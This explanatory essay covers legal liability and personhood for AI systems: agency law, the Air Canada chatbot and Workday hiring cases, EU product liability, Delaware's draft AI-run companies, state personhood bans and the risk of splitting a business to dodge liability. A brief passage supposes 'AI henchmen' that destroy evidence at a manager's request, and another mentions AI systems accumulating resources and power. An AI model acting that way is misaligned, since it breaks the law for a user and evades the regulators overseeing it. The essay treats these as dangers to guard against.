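When an insurer wrongly refuses to repair a family's kitchen, a court has to decide who is liable, even while philosophers disagree about whether software could deserve blame. Courts can do this because a legal duty to pay doesn't require moral fault. They can put the duty on the insurer, on the firm that wrote the software or, if legislators allow it, on a new legal person. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in its own name, whether or not it can deserve blame.

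### Software as an instrument

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), one of the summaries of the law that American judges often consult, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way its user never expected, the user is in the same legal position as someone whose crane or cash register malfunctioned.

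Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly than philosophers do. A legal agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, as an estate agent does for a seller, and must be able to hold rights and duties. Under the Restatement, the claims system can't be a legal agent at any stage, even if it passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency.

The rule works well for contracts. If the stage 4 system agrees to pay a family £1,500, the insurer can't normally refuse to pay on the grounds that no employee agreed.

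Accidents are harder. Suppose the stage 5 system tells the family that it is safe to switch the electricity back on in their flooded kitchen, and a neighbour helping them gets a serious shock. If a clerk had carelessly given that advice, the insurer would probably have to pay, because employers generally answer for their employees' carelessness at work. But someone who uses a tool generally has to pay only if they were careless themselves or a special rule makes them liable. If the software counts as a tool, the neighbour may therefore have to prove that somebody chose, tested or supervised it badly. Calling software a tool can leave injured people worse off than calling it an employee would, which is one reason Diamantis proposed treating some algorithms like employees.

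### A chatbot and a hiring tool

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's web page ruled out claims for travel already taken, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

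The tribunal didn't ask whether the chatbot understood what it had told the customer, and it didn't need to. Air Canada might well have owed the money even if the chatbot had been a fully responsible agent, just as it might if a human employee had given the same wrong answer. A company wouldn't automatically escape liability because its machine had become a morally responsible agent.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the possible agent is the company Workday, not its software. American laws against hiring discrimination apply to employers and their agents. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and every employer had turned him down. Workday replied that it only supplied software.

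In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because the employers had allegedly given it their traditional task of screening applicants. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's claim of age discrimination. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

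Lin's distinction would fall somewhere between stage 1 and stage 3 of the claims system. A supplier whose software only checked dates that the insurer had chosen would probably not be the insurer's agent, but one whose software recommended refusals might be. What the software does therefore matters in law because it helps decide which company has duties.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots should become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed the status. By October 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems don't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building,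 deploying or interfering with them.

There is also the practical objection that a robot without money can't compensate anyone. Somebody would have to fund it, and the law could make that party liable instead.

The European Union has extended its rules on defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, AI systems included. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, while the rules from 1985 still govern older ones. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Some of the provisions suit software that changes:

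- In deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after sale. A maker that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm which that behaviour causes.
- The maker can also be liable for defects that arise from updates under its control.
- If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely, though the maker can still try to disprove it.

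These rules would help the neighbour who got the shock, because the maker couldn't defend itself by saying that the system had taught itself to give bad advice. They close much of the responsibility gap in compensation for injuries, though they don't show that anyone deserves blame. They wouldn't help the family whose claim the system refused, because the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The family would have to rely on their insurance policy.

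The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims based on carelessness still depend on national law.

### Delaware's AI-run companies

An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, as Quinn reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). A draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let an AI agent do this kind of work as the legally recognised manager of an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn.

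The new legal person would be the company, with the AI agent as its manager. The AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. The general rules allow this to be a human being or a Delaware company, but during a 30-month trial only companies and similar entities could take part. The main safeguards are as follows:

- The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash. It also needs enough capital for its particular business.
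- The AI agent must document every action it takes in a signed record.
- Before dealing with another party, the AIC must explain that it is a temporary test, that the state doesn't endorse it, and where to complain.
- The member must be able to shut the AI agent down. Officials can end the test early and order the AIC to dissolve.
- Criminal and consumer-protection law still apply, and an AIC can't be a bank.

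In return, the member gets a liability shield, a rule that protects an owner's money from the company's debts. An injured person couldn't reach the member's money just by arguing that the AIC was the member's "instrumentality" or legal agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for companies to join the trial.

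Despite the shield, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations the violator should have known about. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the AIC's stated purpose.

The draft itself leaves unclear how far the shield would protect the member. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets and no debts loses a lawsuit for $5 million. The member has a duty to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty requires the member to contribute the missing $4 million plus the minimum capital, which leaves the member with almost no protection. But another clause protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member's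 protection would therefore depend on how a court reconciled the two clauses.

### Intentions by law

The Delaware General Assembly draft would also require courts to presume that the AI agent intended everything it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. Courts would also presume that both the agent and the AIC knew every fact the agent possessed or could derive from its "structure, abilities, and training".

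Diamantis wanted courts to treat a company as if it knew what was on its servers. This presumption could go much further with a language model, which might be able to derive facts that no employee would have thought to look for. If the AIC's agent ordered a cleaning product that triggered a rare allergy, and a medical paper in the agent's training data described the danger, the AIC's lawyers would struggle to deny that the AIC knew about it.

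The presumptions would help injured people win cases that depend on what the AIC knew or meant. They wouldn't be evidence that the agent has beliefs or intentions by List's tests. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", and software can do that without understanding moral reasons.

Suppose the insurer put the stage 5 claims system in charge of an AIC. The draft's definition of a trading partner leaves out individuals, so the AIC couldn't sell policies to families during the trial. It could still handle claims for the insurer and hire surveying firms. If the AIC refused to pay for the flooded kitchen, the insurer would still owe the family money under its own policy. But the neighbour with the electric shock has no contract with the insurer, and he might find that the AIC didn't have enough money to pay what it owed him.

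### Who wants AI-run companies?

The best argument for the proposal is that some businesses will let AI agents trade whether or not the law provides for it. John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, make it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a legal identity would make an AI system's conduct traceable and create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect that without one, the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

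A registered company with cash and a log of its actions would be easier to sue than an anonymous program, but the operators most likely to move offshore are also the least likely to apply for a supervised trial. If a business already has an identifiable owner, the AIC gives plaintiffs another defendant but makes the owner harder to sue.

The people promoting the plan also have something to gain from it. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the trial co-wrote the case for it with the founder of the firm helping to build it. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new kind of company as "a huge benefit". Their interest is a reason to ask for evidence that the shield is necessary, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

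In October 2026, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, requested Delaware's safety assessments and details of industry involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The law professor Andrew Baker called the shield excessively generous and said its supporters hadn't justified it well enough. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the trial's results because the draft exempts the records participants submit from the state's freedom-of-information law.

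### No more rights than a hammer

Legislators in other states want to rule out legal personhood for AI. In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield people from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as making sure that people can't escape responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it.

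Legislators in twelve states have introduced related bills since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. This is where several of them stood:

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Ban enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Ban enacted in 2024; a legal challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Ban enacted in 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026; awaiting a Senate vote in April, the last step on record |
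| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 |

The bans differ in what they cover. Idaho's and Utah's measures stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's bill excluded AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", as AI Law Wiki reported in *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for a harm, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The ban on holding corporate office is nearly the opposite of Delaware's proposal.

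Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told a reporter that AI is a tool and "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He also wanted to make it impossible for a company to blame the technology if its self-driving car crashed, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*.

This is a reasonable aim, but a ban may add little to it. Air Canada tried something similar and lost without one. A ban also establishes only that the software is not liable, so a court must still work out which people are. After the Uber crash in Arizona, no statute was needed to rule out charging the car, and the hard question was how to divide responsibility between the operator and the company. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* similarly argues that a blanket ban on AI liability doesn't make companies any more accountable.

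A ban would matter more if a court were inclined to accept an argument like Air Canada's. It would also prevent state agencies from granting some kind of status on their own. It couldn't stop a later legislature from creating its own version of the AIC, because a legislature can normally repeal an earlier statute.

Kentucky's proposal and Delaware's both respond to the fear that nobody will be held responsible for what an AI system does. Delaware's officials want injured people to have somebody to sue, while Camuel wants to stop criminals from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine. The two proposals could largely coexist, since the Delaware draft leaves criminal law in force. They conflict most clearly over who pays when an AI-run company causes an expensive accident and its owner did nothing wrong.

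### Voting on consciousness

Some of the bills also declare what AI systems are. Ohio's House Bill 469 provides that "no AI system shall be considered to possess consciousness". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, when asked how he could be sure, replied that humans bear God's image and that moral agency comes from this.

A legislature can decide who may own property in its state, because ownership depends on law, but it can't determine by vote whether a system is conscious. Supporters of the Ohio bill might reply that it only tells courts what to assume, as the Delaware draft does when it presumes that an AI agent has intentions. A court could in principle apply both rules to the same software, presuming that it meant to cause harm and refusing to consider that it felt anything, though neither rule would be evidence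 of what the software intended or felt.

But a presumption in a lawsuit affects only the parties, while a general declaration can discourage people from investigating. The Regulatory Review compares the bills to a 1996 American law that barred a public health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. The law didn't forbid research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96%. The AI bills don't mention research funding, so the comparison shows only that a similar effect might happen.

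### Ships and rivers

The case for some kind of legal status doesn't depend on consciousness. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can divide and recombine for different purposes. For example, a system could be open to legal penalties without having a vote. The paper argues that people should ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, instead of what the system really is.

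Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind a chain of companies, so the law allows an injured party to sue the ship itself. If nobody pays, a court can seize the ship and sell it, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious or feels remorse.

Leibo and colleagues apply this to an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Years after its owner dies, the system is still running and harms somebody. The injured person can't find an owner to sue. If the law treated the system as a person for this purpose, a court could take its money or order it to stop. The Delaware draft wouldn't solve this, because an AIC that loses its only member has to dissolve.

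The comparison with ships works well for an AI system's money but less well for its software. A seized ship is valuable, and it can't keep sailing. A court that seized one copy of a program might get nothing worth selling, while other copies kept running elsewhere. An order against the system's bank account would therefore be worth more to an injured person than an order against its code. Leibo and colleagues also stress that a legal person has to be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Software is harder to address in this sense than a ship because AI systems are difficult to count.

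Their other precedent comes from New Zealand, where the Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and its status gives people duties to look after it. This status mainly protects the river itself, unlike the ship's, which mainly serves people the ship has harmed. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family who come to feel a similar duty towards an AI system that has preserved a grandmother's stories and advice for decades.

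These precedents show that legal personhood is a flexible device. Leibo and colleagues also claim that communities confer moral personhood, but the example of the ship makes this hard to accept. A court can sell the ship to pay for a collision, and everyone involved can agree that the ship did nothing blameworthy. That agreement would make little sense if legal and moral status were the same kind of thing.

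### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower proposal. It argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without having to give them any rights, and that developers should build agents that obey those duties.

They worry about what they call AI henchmen, agents that will break the law whenever their user benefits. Suppose a manager at the insurer wants to destroy a file of complaints before a regulator asks for it. A clerk might refuse, partly because she would be breaking the law herself and could go to prison. If the law treats the stage 5 system purely as a tool, the system has no legal duty to refuse. The manager would be guilty, but could be punished only if somebody found out. A system that refused would protect the file even if nobody investigated.

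Such a duty can be useful without punishment because it gives developers a standard to design for and regulators something to test. A regulator could order the system to delete the file in a hundred simulated cases and ban it from sensitive work if it complied too often.

In practice, this is mostly a duty on developers to build law-abiding systems, since people would bear the consequences of any failure. Schmitz and Bryson would add that an operator can remove whatever makes a program follow the law. Still, it may be simpler to require an AI agent to obey the rules that already bind a human clerk than to give developers a separate duty for each rule. The Delaware General Assembly draft already does something similar on a small scale. It binds the AI agent to the company's operating agreement and requires the agent to keep records, but gives it no property of its own and lets the member replace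 it.

Rights would be harder to undo than duties. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes the argument that personhood could let AI systems legally accumulate resources and concentrate power. Copying makes this worse because, if each copy could own property and give money to political campaigns, whoever had the most computers could create the most donors.

Giving a system legal duties without rights is acceptable only while the system has no claim to fair treatment. American slave law punished enslaved people for crimes while treating them as property for most other purposes, and almost nobody now thinks their duties made up for the rights they were denied. If a machine could deserve blame, it would seem unfair to blame it without letting it answer the accusation. Lawmakers who give today's software duties without rights would have to reconsider that choice for a system that met the criteria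 for moral responsibility.

### Splitting one business into ten

The strongest practical objection to liability shields for AI companies is economic. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them and give each very little money (paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

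Some invented figures show how this works. An owner uses AI agents to run a delivery business. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $10 million, so the expected harm is

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a year.

Better testing would prevent the accident and cost $60,000 a year, so the owner ought to pay for it. If a single company with $10 million runs the business, the owner will want to pay, because the company has $10 million to lose.

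Now the owner splits the business among ten AICs with $1 million each. The total capital hasn't changed, but an accident can cost the owner only the $1 million in the company that causes it. The expected loss falls to $10,000 a year. The draft's annual tax of $1,000 per company adds $9,000 for the nine extra companies.

| | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Most the owner can lose in an accident | $10 million | $1 million |
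| Owner's expected yearly loss without testing | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra yearly tax | none | $9,000 |
| Yearly cost of testing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cheaper choice for the owner | Test | Don't test |

The owner saves $41,000 a year by splitting the business and skipping the tests. The people at risk from an accident now bear an expected loss of $90,000 a year that nobody will repay. If the Secretary of State had set the minimum capital at a little under $1 million, every company could have met it.

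The Delaware draft offers some protection against this. A member needs separate approval for each innovation it wants to test, and officials could refuse an applicant who was obviously dividing up one business. An injured person could also argue that $1 million was never enough capital for a business that might cause $10 million of damage. But the draft sets no limit on how many AICs one member may own. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make AICs a permanent part of state law if the trial succeeds, and the permanent law might not include the approval process.

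Ordinary companies can split themselves up too, and owners of taxi fleets have done so. With AI, a single defect can also affect many companies at once, because they may all run on the same model. Suppose a hundred unrelated owners each have one AIC with $1 million, and each AIC has a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, there will be about one a year. The company that causes it will be $9 million short, which an insurance pool could cover by charging each company about $90,000 a year.

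If the accidents all come from one defect in the model, the average loss is the same, but the losses all fall in one year out of 100. In that year the companies cause $1 billion of damage and have $100 million between them to pay for it. A pool that had collected premiums for only a few years couldn't cover the damage. The developer is best placed to fix the defect, but Zucca argues that under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm.

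Capital rules modelled on insurance might not cover this risk at all. One common standard requires an insurer to hold enough money to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a given year, which means surviving all but the worst year in 200. A shared defect that causes disaster once in 250 years falls outside that standard. A company could comply without setting aside anything for the disaster, and would gain nothing under the rule by making it rarer.

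According to Zucca, limited liability for AI entities could work if courts added together the assets of all the entities one owner controls, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held enough capital to pay. In the delivery example, adding the assets together would put the whole $10 million at risk again, so the testing would be worth paying for.

### Two ways to misplace the line

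Giving legal status to something that can't deserve blame is not a mistake in itself, and the law does it with ships and rivers, and perhaps with companies. It becomes a mistake when the status lets people avoid costs they should bear, as in the delivery example, or when people assume that whoever takes on the debt also takes on the blame. If the insurer's AIC paid the injured neighbour, the insurer might announce that the company at fault had put things right. Managers who had skipped the safety tests would still deserve blame, and an investigator would have reason to look for them.

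The opposite mistake would be to treat a responsible agent as a tool. The neighbour could still get his money, because the insurer or the maker could be liable as before. But prosecutors might blame the clerk nearest to the accident, even if she had taken every reasonable precaution and the machine had made the choice. The machine would have no chance to explain itself before the insurer erased it. If it was conscious, erasing it might also do it a serious wrong.

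Business owners can already use a legal person to limit what they pay, so a badly designed liability shield could do harm with today's software. Treating a responsible agent as a tool does harm only if such an agent exists, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 haven't identified one. It therefore makes sense to deal with liability first, but these test results are weak grounds for permanently classifying software as a tool.

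The Regulatory Review recommends adding an expiry date to personhood bans, perhaps after ten years, so that legislators have to vote on them again. Another option is to require a review if a scientific body such as the National Academies finds that knowledge of AI systems' mental states has changed substantially. British law on animal sentience lets ministers extend it to new kinds of animal, and a standing committee reports on whether government policy takes proper account of the animals' welfare. None of the American bans or pending bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or a review requirement. The Delaware draft, by contrast, would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it.
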